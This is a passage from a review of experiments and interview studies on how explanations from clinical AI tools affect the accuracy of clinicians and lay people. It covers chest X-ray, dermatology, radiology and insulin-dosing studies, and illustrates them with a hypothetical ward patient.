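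The contrast came from the researchers' discussions with one clinical expert, and they did not test it on both kinds of visit. They did show a prototype to four clinicians and asked them to imagine preparing to treat a new patient. The clinicians responded to the list of factors by asking how a skull fracture could raise the risk of kidney disease, when the patient had had a genitourinary diagnosis, and how the patient's kidney function had changed over time. The prototype could not have shown changes in kidney function, because the model's only inputs were age group, sex and past diagnoses. Even so, the list gave a clinician who didn't know the patient somewhere to start, although working out whether the skull fracture was relevant could take up much of a short appointment.

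The prototype also offered passages from diabetes guidelines, chosen by a language model to put the prediction in context. All four clinicians saw value in this. But when the researchers tested several such models on 71 questions about risk factors, even the best put a relevant passage first less than half the time. Those models were small by today's standards, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, the clinicians liked the idea of having guidelines at hand, and their approval did not depend on how often the software found the right passage.

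Rahman and colleagues found that intensive care clinicians valued explanations in complex or unfamiliar situations, which are not quite the same as unfamiliar patients. One participant, a senior doctor in neonatal care, did touch on familiarity with patients. The doctor thought these systems would help less experienced staff, and also senior colleagues, because "we can't be at the bedside 24/7". These two groups lack different information. A junior doctor reading Mrs Dunmore's alert might need to know why a respiratory rate of 26 matters after bowel surgery. A consultant who has been at home since six o'clock already knows that, but needs to know what has happened since she left.

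### When two explanations disagree

Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024. Half had more than 20 years' experience. The interviews were about a model that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning alarm. The clinicians were shown the cases of two real patients whose alarms the model had correctly predicted.

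For one patient, only one of the two explanation methods listed the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. For the other patient, both methods listed it but ranked it differently. Rahman and colleagues chose correct predictions to make sure clinicians would not dismiss a good alert merely because its explanation was imperfect.

The clinicians were not very concerned about the disagreement. They saw the alert as an addition to their own assessment, and 12 of the 14 said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and consider the explanation alongside everything else they knew. Either list would prompt them to do this. One senior doctor remarked that in medicine different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. Six participants trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's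 not that great", because finding out what was wrong was the staff's job.

This makes sense when the only decision is whether to examine the patient. If one list for Mrs Dunmore starts with her breathing and the other with her heart rate, the doctor on call will examine her either way. The disagreement would matter more if he used the lists to choose a treatment and one suggested pneumonia while the other suggested a blood clot. The senior doctor who was relaxed about conflicting evidence made the same distinction, and would trust a system to prioritise patients but not to choose their drugs.

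The finding is limited as a guide to real wards because the clinicians' tolerance depended on the alert being accurate, which nobody can know when it appears. At Mrs Dunmore's level of risk, about two alerts in three are false, and a doctor might reasonably take a strange explanation as a reason to check the prediction more closely. The interviews included no false alerts, so we cannot tell from them whether a poor explanation would have helped anyone to recognise one.

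The second is that the clinicians saw both lists side by side, so a doctor could say that one method made more sense because it fitted what the doctor already believed about the case. A ward screen would normally show only one list, and a doctor who saw the one without the crucial vital sign would not know that another method had ranked that sign first.

The participants also cared about what explanations contained. Twelve said they would trust a system more if it agreed with their own understanding of the patient, and three worried that ambiguous factors would cause confusion. The same senior doctor said that a piece of information out of context could be "sufficient to make me less certain". These figures count the people who raised a point at least once, so we do not know how many of the others would have agreed.

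### When the system contradicts the clinician

*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that people consider explanations most crucial when the system's result differs from the clinician's judgement. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician said they would open the explanation to find out why the system had rated a patient as high risk if they thought the risk was moderate or low, but probably would not bother if they agreed with the rating.

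That habit would save a lot of time. If the doctor with 40 alerts in a night disagrees with eight of them, he spends 12 minutes reading explanations, at 90 seconds each, instead of an hour. Seven of the clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' study wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, which would make this possible. But he would never see the explanation when he and the model made the same mistake. If both had taken Mrs Dunmore's oxygen to be new, he would have had no reason to open the list that might have led him to ask the nurse.

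Four participants in the Australian interviews thought that a plausible explanation might either reinforce or challenge their view, and one of them, a senior doctor, would "have to rethink" if it was plausible. Rethinking could help when the prediction is right, but a plausible explanation for a wrong prediction might lead the same doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. Rahman and colleagues recommend further research on predictions that are plausible but conflict with what a clinician expects, because their scenarios included none.

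Clinicians disagree about whether a system should suggest a cause. A junior nurse told Rahman and colleagues that an alert should say "up front" that it suspects sepsis, rather than just report a temperature or heart rate. But a nurse educator in Brisbane had seen such suggestions do harm, and described colleagues who became obsessed with sepsis when the real cause was something quite different. Blythe and colleagues therefore recommend that a system not suggest an uncertain diagnosis until someone has examined the patient.

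Their advice seems most relevant to the doctor who has never met Mrs Dunmore. "Respiratory rate 26" leaves him free to consider an infection, a clot or a collapsed lung, while the sentence about a postoperative infection gives him a diagnosis before he has considered any others. But if she does have sepsis, holding back that suggestion could delay her treatment. We can't tell from the interviews which risk is greater.

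An explanation that tells clinicians only what they would expect can also annoy them. Haas and colleagues showed 15 participants, 12 of them cardiologists, three explanations of the same prediction for one patient. Twelve of the 15 liked a bar chart of Shapley values best. Ten ranked a rule last. One criticism of the rule, which listed blood results that a specialist would already know were bad, was that it stated the obvious.

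But the clinicians already knew much of what the bar chart showed. Ten participants said it agreed with their clinical judgement, which seems to have been part of its appeal. Nine said it gave them useful information about the prediction's accuracy, although a chart of how much each factor contributed to a prediction contains no error rate. They were presumably judging the prediction by whether the factors looked right, but they could not tell from a single case whether that was a reliable sign of accuracy.

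Clinicians also use explanations to persuade one another. The nurses in Pittsburgh wanted evidence to justify calling a doctor, and junior staff in Brisbane found that a score helped them to raise a concern with someone senior. A junior doctor in the Australian intensive care study worried that such tools could become "bargaining chips" between members of a team, because people would always trust data in black and white over somebody's intuition. Only one participant mentioned this problem, but it could arise with Mrs Dunmore. The screen shows her oxygen requirement as new. The nurse, who qualified last spring, is the only person on the ward who knows that it isn't, and says so, but the doctor may believe the screen instead.

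### Experience with the tool

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a system is new to its users and matter less as they gain experience with it. Eleven of the 14 participants described learning to trust a tool through repeated use and by seeing whether its predictions came true. An explanation gives a clinician some reason to think a system will be useful until she has seen enough of its predictions to rely on that experience instead. Clinicians in Toronto similarly told Tonekaboni and colleagues in 2019 that they would keep using a model if it was repeatedly right about their own patients.

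Participants thought that clinical experience and experience with a tool both reduced the need for explanations. The two are different, since a consultant with plenty of clinical experience may be new to a system. A senior nurse told Rahman and colleagues that junior staff needed explanations more because they were still learning. Many of the people Blythe and colleagues interviewed said that prediction models would have helped them most at the start of their careers.

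Explanations may not become less important as users get to know a system. Rahman and colleagues interviewed each person once, about decision support tools that were not based on AI, so their conclusion is a forecast of how clinicians would behave, not an observation. The staff in Brisbane had long dealt with regular alerts from a much simpler score, at hospitals that produced nearly 200,000 of them a year. They still wanted to see how much each measurement contributed, though they might not have read an explanation with every alert. Nurses were also frustrated that nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how the score worked.

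Using a model mainly shows clinicians how reliable it is on average, as a hospital's own tests do, so they may still want the reasons for a particular alert.

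## Experiments with correct and incorrect explanations

Experiments can test whether the explanations clinicians ask for improve their decisions, but an average result can hide differences between clinicians. In the 2025 experiment *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the software's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was small enough to be due to chance.

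Neither result shows what happened when the explanation was wrong. To find out, researchers have to know whether each prediction and each explanation is correct, and show clinicians all four combinations of correct and incorrect predictions and explanations.

### Eighty chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024 with 85 doctors and medical students. All had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, so they knew enough to question the software and could still benefit from it. Each read 80 X-rays on a website. Beside each image was a short description of the patient and one finding suggested by the software, such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

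The 80 images came in four blocks of 20. In one block, participants saw only the suggestion. In the others they also saw a heatmap, a written explanation in the style of a radiology report, or both. Kayser and colleagues told participants that each block used a different AI system, so that their opinion of one would not affect how they treated the next. In fact, the same model made all the predictions. The order of the blocks varied at random. The best-scoring fifth of participants earned double pay, which gave people a reason to concentrate throughout.

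Three radiologists judged whether the suggested finding was present in each of 160 examples and rated how correct the explanations were. Kayser and colleagues then picked 80 of these examples so that the advice was right 70% of the time and every level of explanation correctness was well represented. The mixture in a hospital would be different, because wrong advice generally came with much less accurate explanations than right advice did.

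### A case of each kind

Kayser and colleagues counted explanations rated in the upper half as good and those rated in the lower half as poor. They give an example of each of their four combinations.

In the revealing case, the software wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung. Its poor explanations helped participants see that the suggestion was wrong. In the confusing case, the software correctly suggested aspiration, in which food or fluid enters the lungs. Its explanations were again poor, and participants who saw them did worse than those who saw no explanation.

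In the misleading case, the software wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage, or bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs. The radiologists rated its explanations highly, and participants who saw them tended to agree with the software. In the convincing case, the software correctly found pneumonia and explained it well. Participants' accuracy was high, especially with the written explanation.

Over all 80 images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays, because benefits in some cases cancelled out harms in others. Differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated the cases in which the explanation and the advice matched in quality (convincing and revealing) from those in which they did not (confusing and misleading).

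| | Advice alone | With heatmap | With text | With text and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, quality matched (points) | reference | +1.8 | −0.8 | +6.3 |
| Change in accuracy, quality not matched (points) | reference | −4.9 | no clear effect | −3.9 |
| Time per case (seconds) | 36.0 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 43.1 |
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.98 | 3.11 | 1.85 | 2.05 |

The +1.8 and −0.8 come from subtracting one reported difference from another, and both are probably too small to distinguish from chance. The 3.9-point loss narrowly missed significance. The evidence is stronger for the 6.3-point gain from text plus heatmap. Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, which makes a few false positives likely, but this gain remained significant after they corrected for that, while some of the other effects did not. The size of the gain is less certain, since another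 passage of the paper puts it at 4.3 points.

These figures give a rough idea of how good explanations must be to be worth showing. A heatmap alone gains 1.8 points when its quality matches the advice and loses 4.9 when it doesn't, so it breaks even only if about 73% of cases match. Text with a heatmap breaks even at somewhere between 38% and 48%, depending on which figure for the gain is correct. The estimates are too noisy for a hospital to adopt as thresholds, but they show why a display could help with one model and do harm with another, even if clinicians read it the same way.

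### Why text alone misled people

When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only a text explanation were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw text with a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. In the misleading cases, which were the worst, a text explanation made participants about 10 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than no explanation did.

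The same willingness to agree helped participants in the confusing cases, where the advice was right but the text was poor. They accepted the advice anyway and were 6.6 points more accurate than with a heatmap. Over the whole experiment, they agreed with the software 67.3% of the time when its advice came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. Text seems to have made people more likely to accept the advice without making them much better at judging when they should.

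Adding a heatmap to the text removed much of this problem. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined the two, which might have helped them notice errors. If the text describes a hazy area at the base of the right lung and the heatmap highlights the left shoulder, a reader can see that something is wrong without being a radiologist. With text alone, she can only check it against the X-ray, which she finds hard to read. The experiment didn't record how participants used the two together, so this explanation remains a guess.

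### Preference and time

Nearly 78% of participants ranked the text first or second among the four displays, and language-based explanations scored highest on all five qualities in the closing survey. Only 7% ranked the heatmap alone first, and 41% ranked it last. On average, participants also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the system with text, although both used the same model. A hospital that let its staff choose the display might therefore have chosen text alone, which was the most likely to make them accept an error.

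Their preferences were partly right, because the combination of text and heatmap was also popular, and slightly more people ranked it first than ranked text first. Participants also rated explanations as more useful on cases they got right. When they correctly rejected the software's advice, they rated less correct heatmaps as *more* useful, but did not do this with text. This suggests that some of them treated a bad heatmap as a warning.

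Clinicians can also sound more cautious about a system than they are. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues as evidence that clinicians may report scepticism about AI advice and still rely on it. So the Australian intensive care staff who said they would treat an explanation as one piece of evidence among many may intend to do so but give it more weight in practice.

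The explanations increased the time per case from 36.0 seconds with the advice alone to 43.1 seconds with text and a heatmap. These times run from when the case appeared to when the clinician answered, including time spent looking at the X-ray, and exclude the 5% of cases that took more than two minutes. Most of the increase came from the text. Adding a heatmap to the text took another 0.3 seconds, which is no real difference, so a system that already shows text can add a heatmap with almost no increase in time.

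An extra seven seconds on each of 40 alerts would add less than five minutes to a night, compared with an hour at 90 seconds per explanation. But participants in the experiment could only read, with no chart to open and no nurse to ask, and they spent no longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones. The doctor on call can read "new oxygen requirement" in a second or two, but has to walk to Mrs Dunmore's bed or telephone the ward to find out that it is false.

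### Heatmaps on irrelevant parts of the X-ray

Jabbour and colleagues tested more obviously bad explanations in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 American states. They read nine cases of acute respiratory failure online, each with the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case they assessed three possible diagnoses: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

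Two cases came without predictions, to measure how well participants did unaided. Six came with a model's predictions, and one came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Of the 457 participants, 226 were randomly chosen to see a heatmap with each prediction, and the other 231 saw the prediction alone.

Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes, for example, a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common in old age but doesn't indicate whether a patient has pneumonia. The heatmap accurately showed what the model relied on, and any clinician who understood it should have found it absurd.

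Unaided, participants were right 73% of the time.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The biased models harmed clinicians' diagnoses much more than the standard models helped them. Most of the harm was a loss of specificity, so clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 lost points, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant.

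This surprised the researchers. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they had meant the heatmaps to be obviously wrong and had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the model. But nearly 67% of participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. A clinician unaware of this problem may see a highlighted bone, decide that the heatmap is badly drawn, and assume that the prediction has a sounder basis.

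The form of the explanation may also have hidden the fault, since a heatmap marks an area without showing what the model found there. Every clinician in the experiment presumably knew that thin bones are not a sign of pneumonia, but they first had to realise that the heatmap was highlighting thin bones and that the model was using these as a sign of age. They would not have had to work out either of these things from a list like the one on Mrs Dunmore's alert, with "age 82" at the top.

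The wrong prediction was plausible because pneumonia is a common cause of respiratory failure in old people, so a participant who saw it suggested for an 84-year-old had no particular reason to examine the heatmap closely. A participant who did notice the problem with the heatmap learned only to ignore the model. She still had to make a difficult diagnosis, which participants got wrong about a quarter of the time without help.

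Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might describe a model's behaviour better than images do, but that depends on what the text describes. "This prediction rests mainly on the patient's age" would expose the bias, whereas a sentence in the style of a radiology report might describe a faint shadow in the lung and conceal the bias. Text of this kind led Kayser and colleagues' participants to accept wrong advice.

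### When a bad explanation works as a warning

Poor explanations helped some people catch errors in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, but heatmaps highlighting irrelevant regions barely helped in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. These results can be reconciled because a bad explanation exposes an error only if the reader recognises it as bad, which was more likely in Kayser and colleagues' experiment.

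Kayser and colleagues recruited people trained in reading chest X-rays and gave them little to look at besides the images and explanations. After every image, they also asked how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the software was right, which strongly encouraged participants to inspect the explanation. Jabbour and colleagues' participants were general hospital clinicians who had a history, an examination and laboratory results to consider alongside the X-ray and heatmap.

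Even under the more favourable conditions, heatmaps alone helped little. Their 1.8-point benefit in matched cases is close to the two points they recovered when the models were biased. The clear gain came when participants could compare a heatmap with a text explanation, which made flaws easier to see.

In the aspiration case, distrust of the poor explanation led participants away from a correct diagnosis. Training clinicians to spot bad explanations could make this mistake more common unless they also learn to check the advice before rejecting it.

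### Changing the explanation and leaving the advice alone

In most of these experiments, the cases with poor explanations differ from the others in more than their explanations, and may be harder. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, avoided this problem by keeping the advice the same and attaching false explanations to it.

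Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the factors behind each dose. Eight clinicians first used it with its real explanations on 40 cases. On average, their doses differed from those of an expert panel by 1.14 units without help, 1.01 units when they saw the recommended dose and 0.89 units when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from 1.01 to 0.89 could be due to chance. The clinicians' confidence, on a ten-point scale, rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49.

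For ten cases, He and colleagues then shuffled the explanations so that each factor was shown with another factor's contribution. Experts checked that none of the resulting statements could be true, even of an unusual patient. The clinicians did not know about the change. The system helped them less than before and in some cases made their performance worse, with the largest effect on less experienced doctors.

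This is the best evidence so far that a wrong explanation can reduce the benefit of good advice, but the experiment included only eight people and ten cases. He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so the result doesn't show whether the doctors chose worse doses or were only less confident in good ones.

### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

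Some newer systems explain an answer by citing documents. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested one called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, each answered 16 questions about skin disease. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

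Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Three physicians rated the citations for 192 of the questions, and Chanda and colleagues used the majority rating. The percentages they report correspond to the following counts.

| | At least one source supports the answer | No source supports it | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA is right | 143 | 25 | 168 |
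| CORA is wrong | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| Share that are right | 93% | 66% | 87.5% |

These rates were measured, unlike the invented ones in the earlier table of good and poor explanations. A physician should take the absence of a supporting source seriously, since it lowers CORA's chance of being right from 87.5% to 66%, slightly below physicians' unaided accuracy. But 11 of the 24 wrong answers had a source that seemed to support them.

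On 48 occasions, a physician had the right answer and CORA then gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer 23 times out of 25 when they thought no source supported CORA, but only 8 times out of 23 when a source seemed to support it. Those 23 were misleading cases in Kayser and colleagues' sense, and CORA misled the physician in about two-thirds of them.

The citations may be only partly responsible. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and those who found the answer persuasive for other reasons may have read the sources more generously. The experiment also made physicians look at the sources, which they may not do at work. Lack and colleagues cite a figure that fewer than 1% of users of Google's AI-written search summaries click through to check the source. A physician who never opens a link may still be reassured by it, and won't discover that the source doesn't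 support the answer.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about written explanations. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases ranging from easy to difficult, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone. The others received help from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in one of three forms: a brief answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

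The radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the brief answer. Spitzer and colleagues also recorded how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, broken down by whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct.

| | Brief answer | List of five (first diagnosis) | Step-by-step reasoning |
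|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | did not occur |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed over 90% of the right diagnoses and only 30% of the wrong ones. A correct explanation made much less difference than a correct diagnosis. The list of five diagnoses did worst, because people often accepted its first item when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of five may look so complete that readers stop considering anything else.

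These radiologists averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience, so they could often judge the diagnosis from the scan and had less need to judge the explanation. Kayser and colleagues' participants were students and non-specialists, who may have had to rely on the text. That could explain much of the difference between the two experiments.

Another explanation is that the radiologists never saw step-by-step reasoning that was correct but ended in a wrong diagnosis, so that cell of the table is empty. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, text did the most harm when it combined correct reasoning with a wrong diagnosis, and citations misled the dermatologists in the same situation. The result therefore can't show that step-by-step reasoning is safe when every statement in it is true.

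The step-by-step reasoning may not have caused the improvement. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it answered briefly, so the group shown this reasoning also received more accurate advice. Spitzer and colleagues found that the group's advantage remained when they adjusted for this difference statistically. It disappeared when they compared only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this excluded many cases in which help could have made a difference. The figures for wrong diagnoses are also uncertain, because the model was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step.

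A smaller 2025 experiment, reported in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, had similarly encouraging results. Participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Compared with predictions alone, predictions with explanations lowered participants' confidence more when the prediction was wrong and raised it more when the prediction was right. But the differences were small relative to their uncertainty, and the researchers call for a larger study.

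### Patients whom nobody had met

All these participants judged cases from records or images, with few interruptions and no chance to examine patients. Kayser and colleagues asked about one finding per image and warned participants that it might not be the most important one. On a ward, doctors have to decide which findings to look for, and an explanation that draws attention to one may lead them to miss another. Jabbour and colleagues' participants were younger than average. More experienced clinicians might have handled the biased models better, or might have been less used to reading heatmaps.

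Online cases are particularly poor at testing what happens when a clinician already knows the patient, because they give every participant the same facts. On the ward, the nurse knows that Mrs Dunmore uses oxygen at home and the doctor on call does not. If Jabbour and colleagues had included her case, with the false line about her oxygen, either all the participants could have spotted the error or none could, depending on whether the case description mentioned her home oxygen.

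## Who gains: knowledge of the field and knowledge of the patient

Researchers can study domain expertise by giving specialists and non-specialists the same cases. Familiarity with the patient is harder to study because it requires participants who already know some of the patients. Researchers can test online whether an explanation helps a radiologist less than an emergency doctor, but not whether it helps a patient's regular nurse less than a doctor who has never met the patient.

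### When all the advice is right

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave eight chest X-ray cases to radiologists and to physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Each case came with a short description of the patient, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Some X-rays also had an annotation marking where the suggested condition appeared. The advice was always correct, and the researchers attributed it sometimes to an AI system and sometimes to an experienced radiologist.

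Annotations raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66%, which was barely statistically significant. They raised the radiologists' accuracy by 3.41%, which could be due to chance. This fits the idea that an explanation helps most when the reader lacks expertise. A radiologist who reads that there is a shadow at the base of the right lung can find it without help, while an emergency doctor may need an annotation to find it.

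But a gain that is significant in one group and not in the other does not show that the groups differ. The two gains are only 2.25% apart, and the paper's statistical model has no term to test this difference. The analysis also covers only six cases, because one X-ray was normal and another lost its annotation through a technical fault. The radiologists were already so accurate that they had little room to improve, and on the hardest case the annotations seemed to help them a good deal too.

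A larger problem is that the advice was never wrong. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people more willing to accept it will raise their accuracy. A doctor who looked at the marked spot and recognised pneumonia got the case right, and so did a doctor who trusted the advice because it came with a mark. To tell these two doctors apart, researchers have to include some wrong advice.

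### Lay people and primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did this with photographs of skin. Their paper is a preprint, so its figures may differ slightly from those in the final version. *Nature Medicine* published that version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. In the other, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each of 12 photographs, and they could type up to three diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

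Xu and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of support. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others saw a prediction with a heatmap, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can process images.

The lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

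| | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Lay people followed the AI most when its prediction came with a written explanation, whether the prediction was right or wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. The explanation therefore helps on average only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, assuming that people would respond the same way to a less accurate system. This AI was right 83% of the time, so lay people gained on average by deferring to it. An experiment with only correct advice, like the one by Gaube and colleagues, would have shown the gain from written explanations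 but not the loss.

The text persuaded people even when it was poor. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people did about 12 points better with text than with a heatmap, and about 9 points better than with similar images. Kayser and colleagues' participants also tended to accept correct advice that came with poor text.

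In one case, the AI called an irregular but benign mole a melanoma, with the text explanation that its two halves did not match. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations seldom included invented signs but often included features that were only partly present or hard to make out. A lay reader can see that a mole is lopsided but needs some knowledge of dermatology to realize that benign moles can be lopsided too.

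The physicians responded differently. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% with it. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. The prediction alone raised their accuracy most, by about 26 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it least, by about 18. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that adding explanations reduced their accuracy, but it gives no sign that explanations improved it either.

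Written explanations may also have helped the physicians judge when their diagnoses were right. The correlation between their confidence in a diagnosis and its correctness was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with written explanations. A primary care physician who recognizes when she might be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, which may matter more than whether her first guess was right.

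### How much did the physicians resist?

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation for the contrast. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, so she catches a bad explanation. A lay person uses the same explanation to form a first opinion.

This is plausible, but the physicians' results are weak evidence for it. Without the AI, they would have diagnosed only about 11 or 12 of every 100 photographs correctly, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. If a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, she was misled, but her accuracy stayed the same.

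The physicians also made poor use of good advice. Always copying the AI's diagnosis would have given an accuracy of about 79%, but the physicians achieved 33%. Their accuracy was about 60% if any of their three diagnoses counted, so many of them probably listed the AI's answer below their own. Sticking to one's own view protects against wrong advice, but the physicians' views were usually wrong here, so much of the apparent resilience may be under-reliance on the AI.

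Better evidence that expertise protects people comes from comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues also found more "deferential" participants among the students, meaning people who got an image right only when the AI did.

However, the count doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A physician who is right about 11.5% of all images could ignore the AI completely and still count as deferential. If the AI is wrong about two of her images, there is a 78% chance that she gets both wrong too and is counted as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. People who defer may well be less skilled, but less skilled people are also more likely to be counted as deferential when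 they haven't deferred.

### Who answers first

Some participants diagnosed each image before they saw the AI's answer, and the finding that physicians resisted wrong advice comes from this group. The others saw the AI's answer from the start and then reconsidered their decision with it hidden. By the end, the two groups were equally accurate overall.

Xu and colleagues concluded that seeing the AI's diagnosis first leads to worse results when the AI is wrong. The share of lay people who deferred to the AI was 8.4 percentage points higher in the group that saw its diagnosis first, though this could be chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who read written explanations. The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of explanation and order, with about 19 in each, so this increase amounts to about four people. The recommendation that clinicians commit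 to a diagnosis before they see the AI's is sensible, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

On a ward, whether clinicians form an opinion before or after seeing the AI's output often depends on how well they know the patient. The doctor on call had no opinion about Mrs Dunmore before he saw the alert, whereas the nurse had been forming hers for three days. If seeing the AI's output first does make people more likely to defer to it, the doctor is at greater risk than the nurse. A rule that clinicians should decide first would be hard for him to follow, since the alert is the reason he is thinking about her.

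### Why hospital clinicians were misled

Physicians in Xu and colleagues' study lost almost no accuracy when given wrong advice, while hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study lost 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions. Both groups had medical training, so expertise alone can't explain the difference.

Much of the difference between the two groups may come from their starting accuracy. The hospital clinicians were right 73% of the time unaided, so their accuracy had room to fall. A drop of 11.3 points would have left the primary care physicians at almost zero.

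The questions also differed. Jabbour and colleagues asked about three named diseases, and the usual mistake was to diagnose one that the patient did not have. The primary care physicians had to come up with their own diagnoses, and could add the AI's to the list without dropping theirs.

The timing of the predictions may also have mattered, because the hospital clinicians received them together with the cases and may not have formed their own view first. The biased models' errors looked plausible, and most of the clinicians did not know that a model could be biased.

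Explanations had little to do with any of these differences. Heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11.3 points the hospital clinicians had lost, and no kind of explanation clearly beat the prediction alone for the primary care physicians. Wrong predictions misled clinicians more easily in one experiment than in the other, but explanations did little to change this in either.

### Clinicians who are unsure

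A clinician's certainty about a particular patient doesn't depend only on expertise. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked about uncertainty directly in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*. They tested CORONET, a tool that recommends whether to admit or discharge a patient who has both cancer and COVID-19. Twenty-three health professionals made this decision for ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw the recommendation and a severity score. For the other five, they also saw a chart of Shapley-value contributions and a plot that compared the patient with earlier ones.

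The explanations made no significant difference to the professionals' trust, satisfaction or understanding of the tool. When they were unsure what to do, 52% found the tool more helpful with explanations and 22% found it less helpful. This difference came closer to significance than any other result but fell just short. For making safe decisions, 26% found the tool more helpful with explanations and 26% found it less helpful. These ratings are opinions and do not show that anyone made a better decision.

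When the professionals agreed with the tool, they took a median of 38 seconds per case with an explanation and 48 without. When they disagreed, they took 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without, although that difference could be due to chance. An explanation may therefore speed up clinicians who already agree with the tool and slow down those who don't. But the explained cases always came last, so practice could account for the faster decisions.

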